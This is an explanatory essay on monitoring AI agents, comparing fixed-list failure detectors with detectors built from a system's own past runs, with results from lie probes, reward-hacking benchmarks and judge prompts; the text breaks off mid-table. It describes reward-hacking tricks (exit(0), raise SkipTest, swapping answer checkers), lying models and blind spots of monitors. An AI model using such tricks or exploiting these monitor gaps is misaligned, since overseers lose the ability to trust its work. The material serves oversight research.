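# Monitoring an AI system against a fixed list of failures or against its own past behaviour

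## What a monitor compares a system with

Monitoring an AI system means checking what it does while people are using it, so that somebody can step in when it fails. A monitor is a program that reads a record of the system's behaviour and flags the parts that deserve a closer look. To find those parts, it has to compare the record with something, such as a list of known failures or the system's own past behaviour.

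Much of the recent work concerns AI agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop until they have finished a task. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can look up orders, read the returns policy, issue refunds and send e-mail. A run covers one customer's request, from first message to last. The shop records every run in much the same format as *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 345,667 recorded runs from 21 public benchmarks. In that format, a run is a series of steps, each containing a single call to the model (its reasoning, message and tool calls) and what the tools returned. The shop's agent completes 1,000 runs a week, and nobody has time to read them all.

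Suppose that four things turn up in those records:

- The agent refunds the same order twice.
- It starts opening the order histories of customers who never wrote in.
- It has never checked the deadline for returns, not once since launch.
- The shop adds a tool for booking couriers, and the agent, quite properly, begins to use it.

Only the courier tool is harmless. Which of the four a monitor flags depends very largely on what it compares the runs with.

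### The distinction in computer security

Security engineers faced this choice decades ago, when they began writing programs to search computer logs for break-ins, a task called intrusion detection. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Denning (1987) hypothesised that security violations leave abnormal patterns of use in a system's audit records, which log who did what on the machine. Her model uses metrics and statistical models to profile how each subject, such as a user, behaves towards each object, such as a file. It also has rules for detecting behaviour that does not fit the profile. Much of the model's appeal was that it required no knowledge of particular weaknesses or types of attack.

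The rival approach compares activity with patterns from known attacks. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a signature as a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. One of its examples is an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, which are signs of a known piece of malware. If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, a signature based on the old name no longer matches.

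*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares anomaly detection with signature detection. Anomaly detection defines what is normal for a subject and treats as suspect "everything that is unusual for the subject". Signature detection means "deciding in advance what type of behavior is undesirable", then looking for predetermined signs of it and letting everything else pass.

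Most of the strengths and weaknesses of each approach follow from how it treats that remainder. Axelsson says anomaly detection may catch novel attacks and abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to write into a policy, but he warns that attackers may train the detector to classify their activity as normal. Signature detection should catch known attacks promptly, but somebody has to keep updating the signatures. Researchers were already proposing to combine the two in 1988.

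### The two kinds of monitor for AI systems

The same two categories apply to AI, with slightly narrower definitions. A *fixed-list detector* is a monitor built from a list of named kinds of failure. Its makers can write the list as rules ("no order gets two refunds"), train a classifier on labelled examples, or have a language model check the system's runs against the list.

A *self-baseline detector* is a monitor that learns a system's normal behaviour from that system's past runs and flags departures from it. Its makers first choose *trusted runs*, which are past runs they accept as good. From these they compute a baseline, such as how many tool calls a refund usually takes or which tool usually follows another. The monitor then gives each new run an *anomaly score*, which measures how far it is from the trusted runs, and flags the run if the score is above a chosen *threshold*.

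A quick way to tell the two kinds of detector apart is to replace the system's history with another system's and change nothing else. A self-baseline detector will then score the same new run differently, while a fixed-list detector will give the same verdict as before because it doesn't use the history.

In the shop example, a list that includes double refunds catches the double refund, but it misses the snooping in order histories if nobody thought to add that. The snooping is then an *unseen failure* for this list, meaning a kind of failure absent from a detector's list or training examples. The term is relative, since a failure missing from one detector's list may be on another's. A self-baseline detector probably flags both the double refund and the snooping, provided that its baseline covers which orders the agent opens. Unfortunately, it may well flag the courier tool too. It doesn't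 flag the missing deadline check, because this agent normally skips that check, whereas a list with an entry for it would have caught the failure from the first day.

A departure from the baseline also doesn't show what caused it. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents' tool use, traces these anomalies to two primary sources, the user's input and the tools' responses. An unusual run at the shop may result from an unusual customer request or a tampered-with tool response, with nothing wrong in the agent.

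### Where the standard comes from, and who applies it

"Self-monitoring" is an unhelpful word here because it confuses where the standard comes from (a list of failures or the system's own past) with who applies it (the system or an outsider). An *external monitor* is run by something other than the system it watches. A *self-judging monitor* is a model that has to say whether its own action or output was safe or correct. Either kind of monitor can use either standard, so there are four combinations.

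Commercial products provide examples of the external ones. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that watches the environment in which an agent runs for a list of threats: malicious programs, attack tools, container escapes (a program breaking out of its sealed compartment) and reverse shells (connections that give an outsider command of the machine). *Seeing the Invisible*, a page by the security vendor Exabeam, separates confirmed violations, such as a prompt that contains a private key, from "anomaly-based" alerts, such as an unusual spike in an agent's blocked prompts or the first use of a tool. The second group needs some sort of history, because identifying a first use requires a record of earlier use. The examples in the left-hand column below are invented and mainly feature the refund agent.

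| | The system applies it | An outsider applies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard: a list of failures** | The refund agent reads a list of forbidden acts and checks its own run against it before finishing | Google Cloud's search for reverse shells and attack tools |
| **Standard: the system's own past** | The refund agent reads a summary of last month's runs and judges whether this one fits | Denning's profiles; Exabeam's alert on first use of a tool, if the history is the agent's own |

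Most self-baseline detectors belong in the bottom right cell. "Self" refers to whose behaviour sets the standard, not to what does the judging. A separate program usually does that, because a language model does not ordinarily retain its earlier runs, so something else has to store them and compute the score. Storing the trusted runs outside the agent is also safer, because a faulty agent with access to its own baseline could corrupt it.

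Self-judgement without a list or a history does not fit the table well. If the shop asks the agent whether its last refund was correct and gives it neither, the agent can rely only on what it learned in training about correct refunds. It may also be lenient about its own work. Self-judgement is therefore a third kind of monitoring, and the arguments for lists and for baselines don't support it.

### Names that mislead

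Product names are a poor guide to what a monitor compares a system with. Google unveiled Agent Anomaly Detection at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* described it as a combination of statistical models and a language model acting as judge. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers, all of which analyse logs and traces after the fact to avoid slowing the agent down. The first uses lightweight statistical and machine-learning models to flag unusual sessions. The second examines only the flagged sessions, judges whether each is a threat, and explains the verdict in words. The third examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

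The verdicts refer to named categories: tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, cascading failures, rogue agents and resource exhaustion. All but the last have code numbers from a list of agent risks by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses. So the final judgement comes from a fixed-list detector, whatever the product is called. The first layer is harder to classify because Google Cloud does not specify what its outliers are outliers from. If the layer compares an agent with its own past sessions, it is a self-baseline detector. If it compares the agent with the traffic of many customers' agents, it is a third kind of detector, which will tend to flag any agent with an unusual job.

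The order of the layers also matters, because a double refund in an otherwise ordinary session might never reach the layer that could recognise it. However, the list is broader than it looks. "Rogue agents" includes any agent that abandons its declared role or departs from its instructions, so a judge using that category could flag much behaviour that nobody had listed in detail.

*TrajAD* (2026) is a simpler case of the same confusion. The paper calls its task "trajectory anomaly detection", a trajectory being a recorded run, and aims to halt the agent at the faulty step. But its data pair normal runs with runs that were broken on purpose, so a detector trained on them learns from labelled failures. It therefore belongs with the monitors that use a fixed list, and how well it detects kinds of failure missing from that data is an open question.

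The term "drift" is just as ambiguous. It usually means a gradual change in a system's behaviour or inputs, whether harmful or harmless. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a drift detector for coding agents, which forget the user's instructions over long sessions and repeat mistakes the user has already pointed out. The detector's reference is a set of hand-written sentences that Wang calls anchors. Positive anchors describe good practice, such as testing a newly released web page by loading it, and negative anchors describe known mistakes, such as assuming that the release worked because the server reports that it is running.

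The detector turns the user's prompt and every anchor into vectors (lists of numbers that stand for meaning) and measures how closely they point the same way. It then takes the weighted average similarity to the three best-matching anchors on each side and subtracts:

drift score = similarity to positive anchors − similarity to negative anchors

An alert goes out if the score falls below −0.032, or if any single negative anchor matches too closely.

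The monitor does not use the agent's past runs. Its score depends only on what the user typed, not on what the agent did, and the same prompt gets the same score on the first turn and the thousandth if the anchors are unchanged. "Drift" is therefore an odd name for what it measures. Users can mark alerts as right or wrong, and the monitor turns the marked prompts into new anchors, but this adds labelled examples to a list and does not build a baseline.

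Like signature detection, Compass lets unfamiliar prompts through, so it is not an anomaly detector, even though its positive anchors define good behaviour. A prompt that resembles no anchor more than the others scores near zero and falls in a neutral band that triggers no alert.

If the shop adopted a stricter written standard that allowed its agent to use only four named tools, the rule would catch the use of any other tool, including tools nobody had imagined. For tool choice alone, it would therefore cover as much as any baseline. It would still be a fixed-list detector, with "used a tool outside the four" as the named failure, because a person wrote the standard and it doesn't depend on the agent's history.

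Compass also splits the job of applying the standard between a separate program and the agent. The program computes the score, which makes Compass an external monitor. But the alert goes into the agent's context, the text that the model reads before it answers, and the agent can ignore it.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Comparing the two kinds of monitor requires a few measures. Suppose the shop later checks all 1,000 runs from one week by hand and finds 20 failures. Its monitor had flagged 65 runs.

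| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all runs that are failures, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The *detection rate* is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of good runs that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are failures, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

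People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In this week, the false-positive rate is 5%, but 75% of the flags are wrong. Even Axelsson, who defines the false alarm rate as the probability of an alarm given innocent behaviour, elsewhere in the same article uses the term for the share of alarms that are false. He calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate" and mainly argues that it is low when intrusions are rare.

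The unit a monitor evaluates also matters. Google's service evaluates sessions, *TrajAD* looks for the faulty step, and Compass scores single prompts. A false-positive rate of 5% per step is far worse than 5% per run. If false flags were independent, the chance of at least one in a good run of 20 steps would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

When a monitor gives scores, all of these rates depend on the threshold the operator chooses. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the detection rate. Rules have no threshold, but Axelsson points out that their designer can make much the same trade-off by writing a signature more or less generally. For example, a rule against any attachment whose name contains "freepics" would catch the renamed file, but it would also catch a harmless holiday album with that word in its name.

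The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It starts at the corner where the monitor flags nothing and ends at the corner where it flags everything. Flagging runs at random gives a straight diagonal line between those corners, so a useful monitor's curve must lie above the diagonal.

The area under the ROC curve, or *AUROC*, is the probability that a random failing run scores higher than a random good one. Suppose two failing runs have anomaly scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failing run scores higher in five of the six pairs of one failing and one good run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors before choosing one, but it doesn't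 measure precision at the threshold the shop will actually use.

A detector's test score is easy to inflate. Wang tested Compass on 100 invented prompts, half of them in line with good practice and half not. With abstract maxims as anchors, the AUROC was 0.51. Rewriting the anchors as concrete first-person sentences raised it to 0.79, and using a different model to make the vectors helped raise it to 0.84. Wang then turned ten of the test prompts that the detector had got wrong into new negative anchors and scored 0.92 on the same 100 prompts. Wang acknowledges this contamination. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for a separate set of prompts from real sessions, but the section on that set leaves the results for later publication, so the figure is hard to rely on. A random scorer got 0.44 on the invented prompts instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths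 mean little in a test of that size.

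## Detectors built from a fixed list of failures

A fixed-list detector can define the failures it looks for in code, in a set of labelled examples or in a prompt for a language model. This choice largely determines how the detector handles unlisted failures that closely resemble listed ones.

### Hand-written rules

A rule is a condition that a program can check without judgement. To build one, the shop's engineers pick a failure, find a sign of it in the records, and write a test for that sign. For double refunds, the program keeps a table of refunded order numbers and flags any run that refunds an order already in the table.

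The rule flags only a second refund on the same order, but it does so whatever the cause, including causes the engineers never considered, such as a refund tool that times out and leads the agent to try again. It misses an agent that refunds an order once and then sends store credit for the same amount. It also flags a good run in which a customer returns two items from one order a week apart.

Developers often train coding agents by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests, and some agents learn to collect the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two known tricks. `exit(0)` ends the program with a report of success before any test can fail, and `raise SkipTest` makes the testing software skip a test. A rule that searches for `exit(0)` won't find `raise SkipTest`.

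Engineers can avoid some of this by basing the rule on the result instead of the method. They keep some tests hidden from the agent and flag any program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. This covers every trick that leaves the program broken, known or not. But according to *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, failing the hidden tests isn't proof of cheating, because ordinary bugs and incomplete solutions can also cause a program to fail them. The rule therefore works well for catching broken programs, but if the aim is to catch cheating, every honest bug it flags is a false positive.

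Different detectors can also give different rates for the same failure. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4, which failed hidden tests 5% of the time but set off Anthropic's classifier 14% of the time. The hidden tests may have missed some cheating, or the classifier may have raised false alarms. It is hard to tell because Anthropic published few details of the classifier and no check of its accuracy.

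### Classifiers and probes trained on labelled failures

Some failures have no obvious sign that an engineer could write a rule to detect. A lie, for example, can look just like a true statement. For these failures, developers label examples of good and failing behaviour and train a classifier to tell them apart. The labelled examples serve as the list, but nobody can tell from them exactly what the classifier has learned to detect.

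A classifier can work from text, or it can work from the numbers inside the model, in which case it is called a probe. As a language model processes a token (a word or piece of a word), each of its layers produces a long row of numbers called activations. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, built their basic lie probe like this:

1. Feed the model honest and deceptive answers and record the activations at one chosen layer.
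2. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum comes out high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. The formula is P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the row of activations, w the row of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. For a new answer, average the activations over its tokens, apply the formula, and flag the answer if the result is above a threshold.

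Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, consider the overhead of a second language model too high for checking responses while the first is still writing them. But each probe works only on the model it was trained on, so a new model needs new labels and a new probe. LEMON avoids this by reading attention maps, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. It adds less than 8% overhead to text generation and works on models absent from its training data, although moving a detector to a new model does not add any failures to its list. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON only on hallucinations (made-up content) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

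Labelled failures are also scarce, since the worst ones are rare. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a probe may need very few examples of the failure if it has plenty of normal ones. But one of the paper's tasks was spotting spam, which is easy for a modern language model, and the paper cautions that success there does not guarantee success on novel, complex misbehaviour. Generating extra examples with a language model didn't fully solve the shortage, because some of the new spam messages were nearly copies of one another.

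### Tests on failures left out of training

Researchers measure how well a detector generalizes by training it on some kinds of failure and testing it on others. The results are mostly poor.

Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on direct factual lies, then tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They also tried a "follow-up" probe, which reads the activations after the model receives the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in. For comparison, they trained another follow-up probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. Each cell below gives two AUROCs, the first for a layer a fifth of the way through the model and the second for a layer two-thirds of the way through.

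| Lies in the test | Basic probe, direct lies | Follow-up probe, direct lies | Follow-up probe, same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of something false about the model | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
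| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because both probes use the same sort of activations and differ mainly in the lies they were trained on. The activations evidently contain enough information to catch these lies, but a probe trained on other lies doesn't detect it.

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing. It means the detector rated a random honest answer as more suspicious than a random lie 87% of the time. Reversing the score would fix this, but nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples of these lies, and lies with labelled examples would already be on the list. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not help, since the mixture was not the best training set for any of the four tests. Moustafa and colleagues warn that their training data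 were synthetic and quite unlike the test prompts, so some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar prompts rather than unfamiliar lies.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, looked more closely at the denials of hazardous knowledge. On the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 78 lies and 112 honest answers consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They differed only in whether the model knew the answer. But 125 of the 139 lies in the full set were denials, so a detector could reach a high AUROC (0.916) by checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without detecting lies at all.

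Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Al Zami and colleagues describe a probe that ranked these denials well but flagged none of the lies at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. When they set the threshold separately for each dataset, to flag 1% of its honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught at least half of the lies on any model.

In the same paper, however, a probe trained on all the other datasets together had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on the one left out, on Llama and excluding the hazardous denials. More varied examples can therefore help a probe generalize to new datasets, although Moustafa and colleagues' mixture did not.

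The pattern is similar for other failures. The detector in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) transferred fairly well between sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and padding answers to make them longer, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from gaming a coding task was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, also concludes that such shifts in data remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

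Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, ran an easier test. They trained a small language model to answer yes or no to whether a response was reward hacking, leaving out one of six datasets each time. The test is easier because the omitted dataset may contain the same kinds of hack as the other five. Training raised the average AUROC on the omitted dataset from 0.859 to 0.895. AUROC improved on five of the datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth. Training on free-form responses gave an AUROC of 0.997 on other free-form responses, but only 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, below the untrained model's 0.587.

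A trained detector catches some failures that weren't among its examples, but mainly ones that resemble those examples in whatever feature it uses. That feature can be very different from what makes failures look alike to a person. For example, a person would call both inventing a fact and denying knowledge lies, but a detector trained on one may miss the other.

### A language model with a written list

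The remaining option is to have a language model judge each run against a description of the failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluate agents this way in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They list constraints, such as no exposure of personal data and no destructive operations, and a judge model identifies which ones the agent broke. Each violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The refund shop could use the same method on last week's runs.

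An entry in a written list covers whatever the judge understands by it. For example, "No exposure of personal data" covers both a phone number in an e-mail and a home address in a file name, which a programmer would have to anticipate one by one. But what counts as a failure then depends on how the entry is worded. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking under a strict definition, and 25.3% when the definition included heuristic solutions, which use rules of thumb in place of a full solution.

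Good judges can be very accurate on recorded failures. Quan and colleagues gave six models the same prompt to estimate the probability that a response was reward hacking, and tested them on about 5,000 responses. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.962 and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. But for the four strongest judges with results on every dataset, accuracy was 11 to 16 points lower on the two datasets of long runs with many tool calls, which most resemble an agent at work.

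### AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang and colleagues built AutoMonitor-Bench, first released in January 2026, to measure how often such judges miss failures and how often they raise false alarms. It contains 1,505 failures, each paired with a good response to the same task, which makes 3,010 cases in all. They fall into three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations** (1,172 cases) include harmful answers and insecure code. For the harmful answers, Yang and colleagues used existing pairs of responses in which people had marked the one they preferred.
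- **Sycophancy and bias** (962 cases) covers answers swayed by a misleading hint, such as a user's confident but wrong suggestion. A case counts only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it.
- **Specification gaming** (876 cases) covers responses that exploit a loophole in the task, for example by writing a note to influence an automatic reviewer. Two annotators had to agree that the response was gaming the task and not merely incompetent.

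The basic prompt describes the judge as a rigorous safety auditor and requires a true-or-false verdict on whether there is misbehaviour. It names no specific kinds of failure, so the list has one very broad entry and the judge has to decide what counts as misbehaviour.

Yang and colleagues tested 22 models, whose miss rates (100% minus the detection rate) ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-positive rates, though the correlation was moderate (−0.54). The table gives results for four of the models with the basic prompt, as miss rate / false-positive rate.

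| Judge | Safety and permissions | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% | 36% / 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% | 17% / 41% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% | 15% / 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% | 30% / 39% |

Two judges with the same prompt can detect failures at quite different rates. DeepSeek-V3 missed almost none of the safety violations, while GPT-4o-mini missed half. On specification gaming, all four judges flagged about half of the good responses or more.

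The labels may partly explain those very high false-positive rates. The preferred response in a pair can still be bad, so a judge that flags it may be right. Yang and colleagues also chose mostly models that cost under $10 per million output tokens, so their results are only weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

They then tested whether training on known failures helps with unfamiliar ones, using up to 153,581 training examples. After training on insecure code, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from missing 59% of the insecure code in the benchmark to missing none, with a false-positive rate of 3%. But it then missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. Training on the whole collection raised the miss rate for unseen specification gaming from 49% before any training to 70%.

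Miss rates alone make this look slightly worse than it is. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B, and their results let us compare detections with false positives. The table shows the model's detection rate / false-positive rate on specification gaming after training on other categories.

| Training examples | Gaming in coding tasks | Gaming in question answering |
|---|---|---|
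| None | 57% / 47% | 63% / 13% |
| Insecure code | 10% / 1% | 44% / 0.2% |
| Harmful answers | 56% / 19% | 65% / 2% |
| Sycophantic answers | 85% / 79% | 88% / 21% |

In coding tasks, the untrained model's detection rate for gaming was only 10 percentage points above its false-positive rate. Training on insecure code made the model flag almost nothing, and the gap stayed at about 9 points. Training on sycophantic answers made it flag almost everything, with a gap of 6 points. Neither made the model better at telling gaming from honest work. Training on harmful answers did, by cutting the false-positive rate from 47% to 19% while barely changing the detection rate. Training on one category can therefore improve detection in another, but it would have been hard to guess in advance that training on harmful answers would help the model detect gaming in code more than training on insecure code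 would.

### What suspicion adds

Telling a judge to be more suspicious can make it catch more failures without making it better at separating failures from good runs. Suppose the shop's judge gives each run a score from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 50. The double refund scores 80, the snooping in order histories scores 45, and the good runs are spread between 5 and 60. If a more suspicious prompt adds 10 points to every score, the judge catches the snooping, but it also flags every good run that used to score between 40 and 50. Lowering the threshold to 40 would have had the same effect. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the runs hasn't changed.

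The extra suspicion hasn't added anything to the list either. It caught the snooping because the judge had already scored the snooping as rather odd. If the judge had scored it as routine, at 10, the prompt would have needed to add more than 40 points to flag it. An increase that large would also have flagged nearly all the good runs, and a judge that flags every run is useless even though it detects every bad one.

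The benchmark results broadly fit this picture, although real prompts don't add the same amount to every score. Yang and colleagues tried a second prompt that required the judge to name the type of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the evidence. This raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's detection rate from 85% to 93% and its false-positive rate from 36% to 58%. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate rose from 64% to 75% and its false-positive rate from 32% to 50%. Putting labelled examples in the prompt also raised both rates for both models. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly moves a judge along the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

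This evidence is indirect because neither prompt is simply an instruction to be suspicious. The evidence prompt includes an instruction to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence is insufficient, yet false positives still rose for three of the four judges. Yang and colleagues suspect that requiring judges to supply evidence encourages them to read too much into the text. Whatever the reason, the tone of a prompt is an unreliable way to set a threshold.

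Sometimes a prompt does improve the judge itself. With the evidence prompt, Qwen3-14B's detection rate rose from 70% to 80% while its false-positive rate fell from 39% to 36%. Changing the threshold could not have done both. Comparing AUROCs, or detection rates at the same false-positive rate, shows whether a prompt has improved the judge. The text the judge reads can matter as much as its instructions. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the responses, one small judge's AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849, but Qwen 3.5 Flash's fell from 0.977 to 0.950.

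GPT-5 Nano, their weakest judge, had both problems. It gave high suspicion scores overall and flagged 35% of the good responses at the common threshold. A higher threshold would reduce that share, but with an AUROC of 0.817 the model would still be worse than the other judges at ranking the responses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that setting a single threshold from calibration data is simple and effective, but that a monitor's performance is limited by the signal it uses. If the shop wants more flags, it should therefore lower the threshold and use checked runs to measure how many more false alarms result. Adding "be very suspicious" to the prompt would also increase the number of flags, but by an unknown amount.

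### When a judge goes beyond its list

If the judge is a capable language model, it may notice a failure that is missing from the list, although the argument so far assumes it won't. For example, if the shop's prompt explains that the list exists to protect customers' money and privacy, the judge may well work out that reading strangers' order histories is a failure, even though no entry mentions it. Stating the purpose can therefore cover many failures without a separate entry for each. Unlike simply making the judge more suspicious, it also changes which runs score highest.

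Quan and colleagues' results offer some support for this. They gave their judges no categories and asked only whether a response was reward hacking. The four stronger judges were still 98% to 100% accurate on reward tampering, such as replacing the function that checks an answer with one that always approves it. They were only 54% to 72% accurate on manipulation of the surrounding system, such as changing a time limit so that a slow program passes, although there were at most 43 examples of this.

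Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) set a harder test, called TRACE, in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. It has 517 invented but realistic coding runs, of which 249 are clean and the rest contain hacks of 54 types. The judges were not given a list of these types. Deshpande and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 0.45 when it read each run alone. They also measured how well the judges' explanations matched the actual type of hack, which was 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical tricks, such as altering the tests, but only 0.0 to 0.4 for hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information.

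Judges can recognise failures that nobody listed for them, but less reliably when the failure depends on what the user wanted. They often judged a hacked run acceptable because the user had accepted the result, but that acceptance is weak evidence when the user hasn't noticed the hack.

It is also unclear how much the judge infers. The model's training text may well include descriptions of these tricks. A failure missing from the prompt can still be familiar to the model, in which case the judge has a second list that nobody can inspect. To show that a judge works from the purpose, a test would need failures that were absent from the prompt and new to the model. TRACE's 54 types draw heavily on published work about reward hacking, so they don't settle the question.

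Reading runs in batches of up to ten helped the judges in TRACE more clearly, raising GPT-5.2's score from 0.45 to 0.63. The judges' explanations also became more accurate as the share of clean runs in the batch increased. The other runs gave the judges something a list of failures does not contain, examples of ordinary work to compare with.

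## Detectors built from the system's own past behaviour

The builder of a self-baseline detector must decide which past runs to trust, what to measure in them, and how large a departure to flag. Security researchers developed the method for ordinary software in the 1990s, and their early version is still the easiest to follow.

### A program's sense of self

A system call is a request that a program sends to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) defined a program's "self" as the short sequences of system calls it makes in normal use. They took the term from immunology. An immune system can attack germs it has never encountered because it distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones.

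Their detector first reads records of normal use. For each call, it notes which calls come one, two and three places later, and it stores these pairs in a database. It then reads a new record in the same way and counts the pairs that are missing from the database. Suppose this is the normal record:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

In the new record, the fourth call is `open` instead of `mmap`. This creates four unfamiliar pairs, such as an `open` directly followed by another `open`. A record of L calls, with a look-ahead of k places, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here k is 3 and L is 8, which gives 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the new record has an anomaly score of 4/18, or 22%.

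Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a Unix program that sends and receives e-mail. They wrote 112 test messages to cover as many normal uses as possible. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs. The method depends on this number being small, because nothing could have looked abnormal if normal use had produced nearly every possible pair.

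Other programs were easy to tell from sendmail, because roughly 5% to 32% of their patterns were missing from the database of sendmail's normal behaviour. Successful attacks on sendmail were much closer to normal, with 0.3% to 4.2% of patterns missing, and the figure for a configuration error that sent mail in a loop was 1.8%. Normal messages had no missing patterns, but only because Forrest and colleagues kept adding mismatches from normal mail to the database until none were left. The experiment therefore couldn't measure a false-positive rate.

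Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, tested a detector of this kind on live data. They recorded a printing program on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for two weeks, collecting 2,766 print jobs. They built a baseline from 700 randomly chosen jobs and tested it on the rest, with the threshold set to catch the one attack they had. The detector produced about one false positive per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the baseline to 1,400 jobs halved that rate. Some of the false positives were worth knowing about, such as a job so large that the program ran out of disk space. However, the threshold could be unusually lenient because there was only one attack to catch.

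The baseline was also quite specific to its site. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the same printing program on the same operating system at the University of New Mexico. In one comparison, the two sites shared only 141 sequences, 40% of New Mexico's and 29% of MIT's. Both baselines caught the attack almost identically, but if either site had used the other's baseline, many sequences from ordinary printing would have been unfamiliar.

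Neither version of the detector looks at the details of a call, such as which file the program opens. Forrest and colleagues expected the detector to miss an intruder who logs in with somebody else's password, since the programs then behave normally, and an attacker who grabs a file before the program restricts access to it.

### Counting new pairs in the refund agent's runs

The refund agent's tool calls can take the place of system calls. Suppose the shop has three trusted runs, and that the detector only looks at calls that directly follow one another:

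- Look up order, read policy, issue refund, send e-mail.
- Look up order, read policy, send e-mail. (The agent refused the refund.)
- Look up order, look up order, read policy, issue refund, send e-mail. (The customer mistyped the order number.)

These runs contain five different pairs. The table scores four new runs by the share of their pairs that are not among those five.

| New run | Tool calls | Unfamiliar pairs | Score |
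|---|---|---|---|
| Double refund | Look up, policy, refund, refund, e-mail | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Courier booking | Look up, policy, refund, courier, e-mail | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Snooping | Look up (five times), policy, refund, e-mail | 0 of 7 | 0% |
| Unchecked deadline | Look up, policy, refund, e-mail | 0 of 3 | 0% |

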